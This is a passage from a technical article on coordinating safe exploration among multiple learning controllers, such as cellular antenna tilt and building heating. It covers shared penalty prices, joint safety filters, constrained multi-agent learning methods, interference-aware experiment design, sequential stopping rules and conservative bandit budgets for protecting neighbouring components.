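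Dividing a limit into shares also assumes that the effects add up. With the waiting times above, six shares of 11 per cent add up to less than a limit of 67 per cent, but using all six at once would lengthen the wait by 150 per cent.

### A shared price on harm

The multiplier method described earlier can serve several controllers if they use a *shared multiplier*. The seventh cell measures its total loss, raises the multiplier if the loss is above the limit, lowers it if the loss is below, and sends the new multiplier to the six cells. Each of the six explores only if the trial's benefit to it exceeds the harm times the multiplier.

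Suppose the six cells value a trial at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units. The price starts at zero and changes by 0.25 for each percentage point that the loss is above or below 5 per cent:

| Round | Price per percentage point | Price of one trial | Cells that explore | Loss in the seventh cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3 | 6% |

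The last two rows then repeat. The mean loss settles at exactly 5 per cent, but every other round exceeds the limit. A smaller price step does not prevent this, because each trial causes a 2 per cent loss and no number of trials can add up to exactly 5 per cent. Aiming for 4 per cent would keep every round after the first within the limit, but the first round's loss would still be 12 per cent.

Using a price requires little communication, just one number per round and a measurement of the loss. It gives the limited room for trials to the cells where they are most valuable, without any cell having to report that value. But if prices arrive one round late, the loss is 12 per cent again in the second round, and by the fourth round the price is so high that no cell explores. If a neighbour ignores the price, the harm from its trials keeps the price high, so the others explore less.

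### A joint filter

A *joint filter* checks the proposed actions together before any cell acts:

1. Each controller sends its proposed action to the filter.
2. The filter predicts the combined effect on every neighbour.
3. It chooses the permitted combination closest to the proposals.
4. It sends each cell its approved action. A cell that hears nothing by a deadline uses its baseline action.

This is the only one of the four remedies that can check a combination of actions in advance when their effects do not add, if its model represents those effects. The filter would reduce six adjustable trials to 0.83 per cent each, or allow two complete ones. It needs fast two-way communication at every decision, and more computation as the number of cells grows. With three possible tilt changes per cell, there are 729 combinations for six cells and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

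Even the fallback in step 4 can fail. Suppose a trial would make the seventh cell lose 7 per cent, and the filter approves it only because another cell will lower its power at the same time, which recovers 3 per cent. If the other cell's message arrives late, that cell keeps its baseline setting and the seventh loses the full 7 per cent. The filter should approve only combinations that stay safe if any of the cells falls back. It cannot correct the trials of a neighbour that does not take part, but it can treat them as a disturbance. Reserving 2 per cent for one such neighbour leaves room for only one other trial.

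*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compares a central shield, which checks all agents' joint actions, with a factored one, which divides the joint state space among several shields. Each of these shields checks only the agents currently in its part. In simulation, both approaches kept the agents safe during learning, and the factored one scaled better to larger numbers of agents.

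Splitting a shield can bring back the original problem at the boundary between the parts. If three of the six cells belong to one shield and three to another, and the shields apply the 5 per cent limit separately, each allows two trials and the seventh cell loses 8 per cent. Putting all seven cells under one shield would solve this for the seventh, but any division of a connected network separates some neighbouring cells, and the shields on either side have to share a limit or exchange their plans.

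### Updating policies in sequence

The remedies so far coordinate individual trials. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, coordinate changes to the agents' policies instead. Their method, MACPO, extends the single-agent CPO algorithm to agents that share a reward and have separate cost limits. In its theoretical form, each round of learning works as follows:

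1. The agents calculate how each possible action would change the expected reward and costs under the current policies.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent chooses a new policy that improves the shared reward and keeps its own expected cost within its limit.
4. Each later agent accounts for the earlier agents' new policies when it estimates the reward, and tightens its own cost limit according to how far those policies moved.

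For agent *i*, the cost condition in steps 3 and 4 is, in simplified form,

$$J_i+L_i+\nu_iD_i\;\le\;c_i-\sum_{l\ \text{earlier}}\nu_l D_l$$

Here *J*ᵢ is the expected cost under the current policies, *L*ᵢ is the predicted change in that cost from the agent's new policy, and *c*ᵢ is the cost limit. *D* measures how much a policy changes in the state where it changes most, and ν converts *D* into the largest possible error in the predicted cost.

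This margin for error can make learning very slow, because ν = 4γ*A*/(1 − γ)² can be large. Here *A* is the largest change in expected cost that any one action can cause. With γ = 0.9 and *A* = 1, ν is 360. Suppose the expected cost is 1 unit below the limit and six agents share that unit equally. An agent that explores in 5 per cent of its decisions could then raise that share to only about 5.7 per cent in one round, even if its own predicted cost did not change.

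Under these conditions, Gu and colleagues prove that the reward never falls and that every policy used during learning meets every cost limit. The proof requires exact values for every state and action, and initial policies that already meet the limits. The limits apply to expected cost, so policies can meet them and still allow the three minutes a day when too many cells explore together.

Gu and colleagues also assume that an agent's immediate cost depends only on the current state and its own action, so other agents' actions can affect that cost only through later states. Interference violates this assumption, because a tilt change in one cell immediately slows the next cell. The designer can work around this by including the new tilts in the state and counting the harm one step later.

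The practical version uses neural networks, sampled data and an average measure of policy change. These approximations can produce a policy that breaks a safety limit. When that happens, a recovery step reduces the unsafe behaviour. Gu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots whose body parts had separate controllers. Measured unsafe behaviour fell close to zero, even though some runs began with unsafe policies. On live equipment, those early policies would have harmed neighbouring components.

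MACPO also needs reliable messages between agents, because each agent's update depends on how earlier agents changed their policies. If a report arrives late, the next agent has to wait or risk relying on safety margin that earlier agents have already used. The same risk arises if an agent changes its policy more than it reports.

### Using only nearby information

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) keeps the sequential updates but lets each agent act on nearby observations and messages from neighbours. The proof assumes that each policy has the complete state, which the tested agents did not have. In the main test, simulated agents had to reach separate goals while keeping the expected number of collisions to at most one per agent in each run. All agents reached their goals in 100 per cent of runs with three agents, 93 per cent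 with six and 3 per cent with nine.

Policies trained with three agents transferred much better. They had a success rate above 90 per cent with up to 96 agents, although the runs were longer. For collisions, Du and colleagues report only that there were fewer than five per agent. These results suggest that controllers could learn in small groups before working together in larger ones, but they do not show that a limit met in a small group still holds in a large one.

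The method in *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* uses a separate penalty weight for each agent's limit. Agents send their policy parameters and penalty weights only to immediate neighbours, and estimate those of other agents from the messages their neighbours pass on. Individual links may fail temporarily, as long as the links that work at some point during each fixed number of rounds together connect the whole network.

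Agents have to send their rewards and costs further, because even at the smallest settings each agent needs them from agents up to three links away. In the paper's simulation, 25 wireless transmitters form a five-by-five grid, and those that can use the same access point are neighbours. Three links cover the whole grid from the centre and 16 of the 25 transmitters from a corner, so an agent can need information from most of a small network.

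The convergence proof assumes that the agents try every joint action in every state with positive probability. The six cells would therefore sometimes all explore at once when the seventh is busiest, which a safety filter should prevent. According to the paper, convergence also does not ensure that the final policy meets its limits. In the simulation, the limit is on how often each transmitter sends, not on the collisions it causes for others.

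### SafeDiSTL and shared blame

When several agents break a shared limit, penalising them equally can discourage some of them from actions that were correct. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the others continue forwards, but an equal penalty pressures all three to change and can leave them stuck.

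SafeDiSTL penalizes the team whenever a violation exceeds the worst so far in that run. It divides the penalty according to how strongly each agent's action affects the safety margin over the whole run. For example, suppose the seventh cell's loss exceeds its limit by 2 percentage points more than at any earlier point in the run. If the six cells' influences are in the ratio 3:1:1:1:0:0, they receive penalties of 6, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, which average 2.

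In one test, four simulated agents had to pass through gaps in two barriers while staying close enough together to relay messages. The table gives the percentage of runs in which all four reached the goal, kept the distance limit throughout, or did both:

| Training method | Reached the goal | Kept the limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 51.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MACPO | 11.9 | 31.3 | 4.4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian (a price-based method by Gu and colleagues) | 53.0 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
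| SafeDiSTL | 71.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |
| Equal blame, with a cost at every step | 12.6 | 90.4 | 12.0 |

SafeDiSTL was both safe and successful about ten times as often as MACPO. Its lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian was much smaller and came from reaching the goal more often, since the two stayed within the limit about equally often. The last row shows that agents can satisfy a limit by making little progress.

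A controller with these results would not be ready for live trials without other protection. It broke the limit in 45.3 per cent of runs, so if runs are independent, the chance of ten in a row without a violation is about 0.2 per cent. The limit included a 5 per cent buffer, so some of these violations may not have broken contact between the agents. But these figures come from simulations run after 15 million training steps, and do not measure the harm the agents caused while learning. The method also adjusts its penalty for violations according to the mean violation, so it does not require every run to be safe. On live equipment, a joint filter would still have to check the agents' proposals, with a baseline controller ready to take over.

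Another of Zheng and colleagues' tests closely resembles the six-cell example. Six traffic regions send vehicles through a shared central region that must not become too full. Compared with a method that had no limit, SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips and reduced the time above the limit by 99.7 per cent. MACPO eliminated overloads but completed only 48 per cent as many trips.

In the traffic test, dividing the blame equally worked about as well as SafeDiSTL, with 79 per cent of the trips and 0.5 per cent of the overload time. Precise blame seems to matter less when all agents affect the shared region in similar ways. In the simplest version of the load-carrying task, where the robots had to make different corrections, the equal-blame method was safe and successful in only 0.2 per cent of runs, compared with 35.6 per cent for SafeDiSTL. The rule for updating the penalty also mattered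 in the traffic test. When Zheng and colleagues changed only that rule in the equal-blame method, the agents overloaded the central region as much as if there had been no limit.

SafeDiSTL measures how strongly an action affects the safety margin, but not in which direction. A cell that lowers its power to help the seventh cell could therefore receive as much blame as one that harms it. The calculation also needs a simulator that can compute how a small change in each action would alter the outcome. A live network can't provide this, so the operator must use measurements to find which trial caused a loss.

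### Load balancing and handover tuning

Controllers can also conflict within a single cell. *Load balancing* moves phones from busy cells to quieter ones, and *handover tuning* tries to prevent dropped calls and needless switches between cells. Tu, Chen and colleagues, in *Applying deep reinforcement learning for self-organizing network architecture*, explain how these two functions can undo each other's work because they adjust the same setting. A phone in cell *i* triggers a handover to cell *j* if, for a set time,

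$$M_j+O_{ij}>M_i+H_i$$

where *M* is the measured signal strength, *H*ᵢ a margin against needless switching and *O*ᵢⱼ an offset that both functions can change. With illustrative values in decibels (dB), a conflict develops as follows:

1. The margin is 2 dB and the offset zero, so phones move when cell *j* is more than 2 dB stronger.
2. Cell *i* becomes busy, and load balancing raises the offset to 5 dB. Phones now move while cell *j* is still up to 3 dB weaker.
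3. Some of these phones lose their connection soon after moving. Handover tuning lowers the offset to 1 dB.
4. Phones stay longer in cell *i*, its load rises, and load balancing raises the offset again.

An impact check that measures only load would allow the change in step 2, and one that measures only dropped calls would allow the change in step 3. If both functions learn by trial, each may also wrongly treat the other's correction as a result of its own action.

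A late message can also make phones switch back and forth between cells. Load balancing requires cell *j* to lower its offset for phones moving back to cell *i*. If the message is late, cell *j* keeps its offset at zero. Assuming it has the same 2 dB margin, its phones then return when cell *i* is more than 2 dB stronger. A phone for which cell *i* is 2.5 dB stronger therefore meets the conditions for moving in both directions. To prevent this, the sum of the two offsets must not exceed the sum of the two margins.

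A joint limit could resolve the main conflict between handover tuning and load balancing. Handover tuning would set the range of offsets at which few calls drop, and load balancing would choose only within that range. If the cell were still overloaded at the edge of the range, load balancing would have to move phones to a different neighbour. Taking turns does not resolve the conflict, because the two functions already alternate.

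Tu and colleagues review several existing schemes. One predicts network performance from phone measurements before choosing settings, and it resolved conflicts in simulation. Another uses a single system, based partly on reinforcement learning, to adjust handover settings for both goals, and it performed better than separate functions running at the same time. Tu and colleagues propose a deep reinforcement learning agent to coordinate both functions, but they have not yet implemented or evaluated it.

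A coordinator of this kind still needs a separate limit on dropped calls, because with only a weighted reward it could drop more calls to improve load balance.

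## Measuring neighbour effects after a trial and reversing it

Most of the earlier checks rely on a prediction, which can be wrong if the model omits a link or a neighbour is busier than usual. The operator therefore also has to measure how the trial affected the neighbours, and undo it if it harmed them too much. The effect is difficult to measure because a neighbour's performance also changes for unrelated reasons.

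### Separating the trial from other causes

Roy, Applegate and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Service Performance Impact of Self-Organizing Network Actions*, compared two halves of a month's data from 643 cell towers and found 119 unusual drops in download speed. In 114 cases, traffic, handovers or radio conditions were also unusual. They traced the other five to configuration changes and upgrades. Conference notes from the University of Cambridge add weather, outages and leaves on trees to the possible causes. Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, explain that buildings have the same problem, because changes in weather and occupancy make it impossible to test two heating or cooling controllers under equal conditions.

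Roy and colleagues' tool, Veracity, learns from past data how service quality depends on load, handovers and radio conditions. After a change, it compares the measured quality with the model's prediction for the new conditions. At one stadium, fewer connection attempts succeeded after engineers switched on load-balancing software. An older tool, which used only past success rates, identified the software as the cause, while Veracity attributed the drop to heavier traffic.

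This correction can hide harm to a neighbour, because a tilt trial harms the next cell mainly by adding load and interference. If a trial pushes 200 phones into that cell, Veracity will predict slower downloads there and report no impact. In one field trial, signal quality fell after the automated software started, download speed stayed the same, and Veracity reported an improvement. That conclusion is right only if the software did not cause the drop in signal quality. When measuring neighbour effects, the operator should correct only for conditions that the trial cannot change, such as the weather or attendance at a match.

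### When the trial affects the controls

The operator can also rule out outside causes by comparing the target with a control group of similar components that were left alone. Bad weather, for example, affects both, so its effect cancels out. But the comparison fails if the trial also affects the controls, a problem statisticians call *interference*. Radio interference is only one possible cause.

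Suppose a trial tilt raises the target's performance by 6 units and lowers that of two neighbours by 3 units each. If the operator uses the neighbours as controls, the comparison gives

$$6-(-3)=9,\qquad\text{but the total change is}\qquad 6-3-3=0$$

The trial only moved performance from the neighbours to the target, yet it appears to have produced a gain of 9. More harm to the neighbours would increase this apparent gain, so a controller rewarded on this comparison would learn to choose tilts that harm them.

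Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, define the quantities involved. Let μ_T(*p*) and μ_C(*p*) be the average outcomes of treated and control units when a share *p* of all units receives the treatment. The *spillover* is the change in the controls, *s*(*p*) = μ_C(*p*) − μ_C(0). The usual comparison can then be written as

$$\mu_T(p)-\mu_C(p)=\big[\mu_T(p)-\mu_C(0)\big]-s(p)$$

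The term in brackets is the treated units' own change. In the example, this change is 6 and the spillover is −3. To learn what would happen if every unit received the treatment, the experimenter needs a different quantity, the *total treatment effect* μ_T(1) − μ_C(0).

### How large the error can be

In Spang and colleagues' laboratory, ten applications shared a link with a capacity of 10 gigabits per second, and each used either one or two connections. If connections share the link equally, the first application to open a second one raises its speed from 1 to 1.82 gigabits per second, while the other nine each fall to 0.91. Comparing the first application with the others gives a speed advantage of 100 per cent, although the total is unchanged. When all ten applications used two connections, none was faster than when they all used one, and the share of data they had to resend had tripled.

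Spang and colleagues then ran a test with the video company Netflix, which had capped the data rate of its videos during the pandemic to relieve congested networks. They used two similar links to the same internet provider and capped 95 per cent of sessions on one and 5 per cent on the other. The test lasted five days and covered about 14 million sessions:

| Measure | Comparison within each link | Mostly capped link against mostly uncapped link |
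|---|---|---|
| Average download speed | 5% lower | 12% higher |
| Minimum delay | 5% and 12% higher | 24% lower |

Comparing capped with uncapped sessions on the same link gave the wrong direction of effect for both measures. Capping relieved the whole link, so the speed of uncapped sessions also rose, by 16 per cent, and the comparison left out most of the benefit. The exact effect sizes come from one pair of links, which were not perfectly matched because one already had about 20 per cent more sessions with interrupted playback. Netflix has thousands of such links, but only these two were suitable for the test.

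A similar error can make a heating controller appear to save more than it does. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a controller that lowered the temperature in a quarter of a building over five cold days. Heating that quarter cost $1.83 less. But heat flowed in from the rest of the building, where the cost rose by $1.21, so the real saving was $0.62. Measuring the temperature in the rest of the building would not have revealed this, because the existing heating kept it constant.

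When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error relative to the true saving is

$$\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where α₁₂ is the heat flow per degree between the controlled zone and its neighbour, and α₁₀ is the flow per degree between the controlled zone and the outdoors. These were 90 and 45 watts, so the formula gives 200 per cent, close to the simulated 195. For a room with no outside wall, the entire apparent saving is false. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 field studies in commercial buildings, 46 of which controlled only part of a building. None of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent zones.

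An operator can correct the error by calculating the neighbour's loss directly. In this building, cooling the controlled zone by one degree draws 90 watts of heat from its neighbour. The calculation avoids having to estimate how much energy the building would otherwise have used, but it requires good values for the heat flows, which are hard to obtain.

### Clusters and buffers

If the operator measures the target and the neighbours it affects as one *cluster*, a transfer between them won't be counted as a gain. In the tilt example, the cluster's total change is zero. The operator can compare this with the change in a similar cluster elsewhere. To test a policy intended for every cell, the operator can apply it to every cell in some randomly chosen clusters and to none in the others.

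Cells at the edge of a cluster still affect cells in the next one, which biases the estimate. *Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference* (2023) explains that using a few large clusters reduces this bias, because fewer units are near a boundary, but increases variance. On a square grid of 3,600 cells, dividing the grid into 3-by-3 clusters gives 400 clusters to compare, but 89 per cent of the cells are at an edge. Using 20-by-20 clusters reduces this to 19 per cent but leaves only nine clusters, so one unusual cluster can distort the result.

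*Buffer* cells between the treated and control groups keep the controls further from the trial. Researchers usually exclude the buffer from the analysis, but *Embracing Spillover* (2026) argues that the spacing can make it impossible to test whether the effect spreads between clusters. Excluding the buffer is a particular problem in safe exploration because those cells are likely to be harmed most. The operator should keep them out of the control group but report their results separately. With distant controls that don't change, the tilt trial then shows a gain of 6 in the target and a loss of 3 in each buffer cell.

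### Switching a whole area over time

In a *switchback* experiment, the whole area alternates between the new policy and the old one, so it serves as its own control. Luo and colleagues' cooling trials used a similar design, alternating controllers daily. Spang and colleagues recommend choosing the policy for each interval at random, and suggest one-day intervals for internet traffic. When they reconstructed such an experiment from the Netflix data, its results agreed with those from the paired links. A single before-and-after comparison gave biased results for some measures, including download speed, probably because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic.

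The weakness of this design is *carryover*, in which one interval's effects continue into the next. Suppose a plant alternates between policies every 40 minutes, and the new policy warms a neighbouring reactor exactly 40 minutes later. All the warming occurs while the old policy is running, so the new one appears to cool the reactor. Randomizing the order would spread the warming evenly over both policies, and the measured effect would be about zero. With two-hour intervals, the operator could discard the first 40 minutes of each and measure the effect correctly.

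Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate how carryover affects the error of a switchback experiment. In the systems they study, the error of a standard switchback shrinks with the length *T* of the experiment as *T*^(−1/3), so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long. Without carryover, the experiment would need to be only four times as long, and discarding the data from the start of each interval brings the requirement close to that.

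A switchback also contains less information than the amount of data suggests. Ten days of minute-by-minute readings give 14,400 measurements, but if the policy changes only once a day, there are only ten assignments to compare. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the same point and provides a test that remains valid with few intervals if the experimenter knows how long carryover lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of switchbacks to find out how long it lasts.

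*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against the switchback design when carryover is large, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly. The design is also a poor first test of an unknown policy because it exposes the whole area at once. Spang and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and accuracy, in which small tests harm fewer users if the policy is bad but can misestimate its effect at scale.

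### Learning while units affect each other

Some recent *bandit* algorithms account for interference. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among actions and observes only the reward of the one it chose. Its *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of units, but *Multi-Armed Bandits with Network Interference* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that an algorithm can keep regret low if only a few neighbours affect each unit, even when it doesn't know which ones. If each cell has three tilt options, a cell and its six neighbours have only 2,187 combinations, however large the network is.

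*Graph-Dependent Regret Bounds in Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (Jamshidi, Shahverdikondori and Kiyavash, 2025) gives bounds on regret that depend on the network's structure, and an algorithm that nearly reaches them. But low regret doesn't protect individual neighbours. In the tilt example, the total reward doesn't change, so maximising it gives no reason to avoid the trial.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* that an algorithm that concentrates on the best action collects little data on the others, so its estimates for them are poor. Quickly abandoning a harmful tilt reduces the harm to neighbours, but the operator then learns little about how harmful that tilt is, and a safety filter may need that information later.

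### A staged trial

A staged trial limits the harm that can occur before the operator has a reliable measurement:

1. The operator records the current settings of the target and its neighbours, and sets a limit on harm to each neighbour.
2. The controller makes the smallest useful change, such as one degree of tilt.
3. During an *observation window*, the operator measures the target and every neighbour within the check radius.
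4. If a *stopping rule* finds too much harm, the system restores the old settings. Otherwise it may take the next step.
5. After a reversal, the operator checks that the neighbours have recovered.

The location of the first step also matters. In *Reflection*, Qureshi, Mahimkar and colleagues recommend field tests at selected sites before an operator upgrades a whole cellular network. A test at an isolated site would put few neighbours at risk, but for the same reason it would reveal little about neighbour effects.

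Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa (2016), in *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, describe a stopping rule for automated changes to phone networks. It covers the target and its direct neighbours. For each cell, the software calculates χ, the average number of standard deviations by which its performance indicators differ from normal, and smooths it over time:

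$$\tau_t=\alpha\chi_t+(1-\alpha)\tau_{t-1}$$

The weight α is 0.2 for small deviations and rises to 0.8 for large ones. A change becomes a candidate for reversal when the average τ in the area falls below −1.75.

The smoothing lets the controller finish a series of adjustments that temporarily reduces performance. In a simulation with 32 cells, two rules without smoothing kept interrupting the adjustments, and the network never returned to normal. The smoothed rule gave the best final performance. But if a cell's χ stays at −1.5, τ approaches −1.5 and never triggers a reversal. Averaging over the area can also mask severe harm to a single cell, as any limit on mean harm can. If one of seven cells has a τ of −6 and the others are normal, the average is only −0.86.

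Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa's method of calculating deviations can also understate severe harm. In their example, the share of successful handovers falls from over 99 per cent to 90.2 per cent. They include the new reading when calculating the standard deviation, so the fall scores −2.26. Leaving it out would give about −31. With only six earlier readings, even a fall to zero would score no lower than −2.27 by their method.

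### Windows that are too short and tests that are too frequent

A short observation window can miss delayed harm. Suppose a trial will eventually warm a neighbouring unit by 5 degrees, but the change passes through the tank described earlier, which transmits 63 per cent of a change in 30 minutes. After ten minutes the unit has warmed by only 1.4 degrees, which is within a 2-degree limit, but it exceeds that limit about five minutes later. An engineer who knows the tank's response can calculate that 28 per cent of the change arrives in the first ten minutes, and use the 1.4-degree rise to predict the full 5 degrees.

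On a phone network, the window may also have to include a busy period. Tsvetkov, Ali-Tolppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Steiner Tree-Based Verification Approach for Handling Topology Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, note that significant changes in load or download speed appear only when enough people are using the network. An antenna tilt that looks harmless at three in the morning may overload a neighbouring cell at six in the evening. But a longer window makes it harder to tell which of several changes caused a problem, and leaves a harmful setting in place for longer.

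Testing more often finds harm sooner but produces more false alarms. Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly indicating harm, and every test uses new, independent data. With one test an hour, a harmless trial has a 71 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a day. With separate hourly tests for each of six neighbours, at least one false alarm a day is almost certain.

*Sequential tests* avoid this by controlling the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial, however often the operator looks. For example, suppose a neighbouring cell normally drops 1 per cent of calls, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2 per cent. A score starts at 1. It doubles with each dropped call, because a drop is twice as likely under the higher rate, and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 with each completed call. The operator reverses the trial if the score ever reaches 20. If the drop rate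 is still 1 per cent, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate has doubled, the score reaches 20 after roughly 800 calls, about 16 of them dropped.

Netflix uses sequential tests for new software. In a *canary test*, it gives the new version to randomly chosen users. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains that the company should detect problems in real time and stop quickly to limit harm to these users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that sequential testing has found bugs and can stop a test automatically. The method controls false alarms from checking the results repeatedly, but it does not correct for interference between users of the new and old versions, so comparing the two groups shows no harm if the new version slows both equally.

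### When reversal fails

Restoring the target's old setting doesn't always restore the neighbours. A driver cannot undo a collision by releasing the brake, and lowering the temperature again does not repair a spoiled batch of product. If a trial raises a feeder's voltage and a protection device disconnects some customers, restoring the normal voltage may not reconnect them, because someone may first have to reset the device. In the earlier reactor example, the temperature kept rising after the controller restored the cooling.

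Reversal can also fail because a neighbour has adapted. Suppose the target tilts its antenna up, and the next cell's controller responds by tilting its own antenna down to reduce the overlap. If the target then returns to its old tilt, the streets between them may be left without coverage. The operator should restore both settings together, or undo the changes in small steps.

When several trials overlap, the operator may not know which one to undo. Tsvetkov and colleagues describe two changed cells that share a neighbour whose performance has dropped. Undoing both changes may remove a useful one, while undoing them in turn takes longer. *A graph coloring approach for scheduling undo actions in self organizing networks* uses the network's structure to find sets of cells that the operator can safely restore at the same time. In one 4G network, a day's plan contained 168 undo actions, 166 of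 them in the first time slot. Reversing so many changes at once makes it hard to tell which ones caused harm. Reversal also does not help when the problem has an outside cause, such as a stadium crowd.

### Which harms can wait for a measurement

Monitoring can prevent permanent harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{reverse}}+t_{\text{respond}}<t_{\text{permanent}}$$

The first three terms are the times needed to detect the harm, restore the old setting and stop the harm from growing. The last term is the time from the start of the harm until it becomes permanent. Monitoring can work if a product spoils after 30 minutes of warming and those three steps take 12 minutes in total, but not if a protection device trips within a second and the meter reports once a minute.

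| Harm to the neighbour | What reversing the trial achieves | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slower downloads | Speed usually recovers | Monitoring, with a limit on the length of the trial |
| An office slightly too warm | Temperature recovers after a delay | Monitoring, with a window longer than the delay |
| Loss of phone coverage | Coverage returns, but an emergency call may already have failed | Check beforehand |
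| Tripped protection device | Supply may stay off | Check beforehand |
| Spoiled product | Nothing for the affected batch | Check beforehand, unless the change is slow enough to catch |
| Collision | Nothing | Check beforehand |

Even where monitoring is enough, users will still have had a slow connection during some trials, so the operator should also limit the total harm from repeated trials. If nobody knows how quickly a neighbour responds, the operator should treat the possible harm as permanent and begin in a simulator or with a change too small to cause that harm.

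## What protecting neighbours costs in learning

When an impact check blocks a trial, the controller doesn't get the measurement that trial would have produced. Often this only delays learning, because the controller can reach the same setting later in smaller steps. But if the best setting lies beyond settings that nobody can yet show to be safe, the check may permanently prevent the controller from reaching it.

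To separate these two costs, let *r*\* be the highest mean reward of any setting that is acceptable to the neighbours, and *r̂* the highest among the settings that the check will ever approve. If the controller's setting at step *t* has mean reward *r*ₜ, its regret over *T* steps, compared with using the best acceptable setting from the start, is

$$T\,(r^*-\hat r)\;+\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat r-r_t)$$

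The sum grows more and more slowly as the controller learns, while the term before it keeps growing at a constant rate. If *r*\* is 10 and *r̂* is 9, the controller loses one unit at every step, however much data it collects.

### A budget for trial hours

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind the revenue of the old one at any time. They require that

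$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t$$

where μ₀ is the expected reward of the default action, μ with subscript *I*ₛ that of the action chosen in round *s*, and α the share that the company can afford to lose. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the *budget*. The default action adds αμ₀ to it in every round, and poor trials use it up.

An operator can use the same arithmetic to protect a neighbour. Suppose the neighbour earns 100 an hour under the baseline controller, a trial might cut this to 60, and the operator must preserve 95 per cent of the baseline earnings. Each baseline hour adds 5 to the budget and each trial hour uses 35, so seven baseline hours build enough budget for one trial hour. Over the eight hours the neighbour earns 760, which is 95 per cent of 800.

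This limit allows the neighbour's supply to drop to 60 for three hours a day. A business that looks only at its monthly income might accept that, but a machine that fails whenever its supply falls below 80 would fail three times a day. The budget also has no cap, so after 30 days without trials it holds 3,600, enough for 102 trial hours in a row. An operator could prevent this by capping the budget at 35, so that a single trial hour uses it up.

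Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, doesn't assume that the worst result is known. Each round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm calculates an upper and a lower estimate of every action's expected reward (UCB stands for upper confidence bound).
2. It picks the action with the highest upper estimate as its candidate.
3. It calculates what the budget would be if this action, and all earlier ones, earned only their lower estimates.
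4. If the result is zero or more, it takes the candidate action. Otherwise it takes the default.

An action that the algorithm has never tried has a lower estimate of zero, so the budget must cover a complete loss of the neighbour's earnings. In the example, the first trial must wait 19 baseline hours instead of seven.

A simpler approach, BudgetFirst, uses the default until the budget covers the largest loss that ordinary learning could cause, and then learns without restriction. This multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), which is 40 if α is 0.05 and the default earns half the maximum reward. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the regret, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an added term in the worst case, even if the limit applies only at the end.

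These regret results assume that the protected quantity is the learner's own reward. When a separate neighbour bears the harm, the target's best setting might use up 35 of that neighbour's budget every hour. The controller could then run this setting for only one hour in eight, even after learning everything about it.

Each trial also uses more of the budget when the neighbour recovers slowly. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the method to systems whose state carries over from one step to the next, and points out that returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once. If the neighbour earns 60 during the trial and 80 in the following hour, the two hours together use 50 of the budget. Recovering that takes ten normal hours, so the operator can run only one trial every twelve hours.

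### A limit on every hour

A stricter rule applies the 95 per cent to each hour separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) similarly requires the expected reward in every round to reach a fixed share of the baseline's. In the example, the rule forbids the trial until the lower estimate of the neighbour's earnings reaches 95. If the estimate is right, the neighbour's expected earnings don't fall below 95 in any hour.

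If the trial really would reduce earnings to 60, the ban is correct. But the true figure might be 98, with an estimate that ranges from 60 to 105 because nobody has tried the setting. The rule then blocks a harmless trial that would have narrowed the range.

If the controller can vary its action continuously, it can run a smaller trial instead. When harm is proportional to the size of the change, a change one eighth as large reduces the neighbour's earnings to 95 and is allowed every hour. The table compares eight hours of each plan, using the sum of the squared trial sizes as the measure of information. This sum determines how precisely the controller can estimate a proportional effect when the measurement error is the same every hour.

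| Plan for eight hours | Neighbour's total earnings | Neighbour's worst hour | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 800 | 100 | 0 |
| One full trial, seven baseline hours | 760 | 60 | 1 |
| An eighth-size trial every hour | 760 | 95 | 1/8 |

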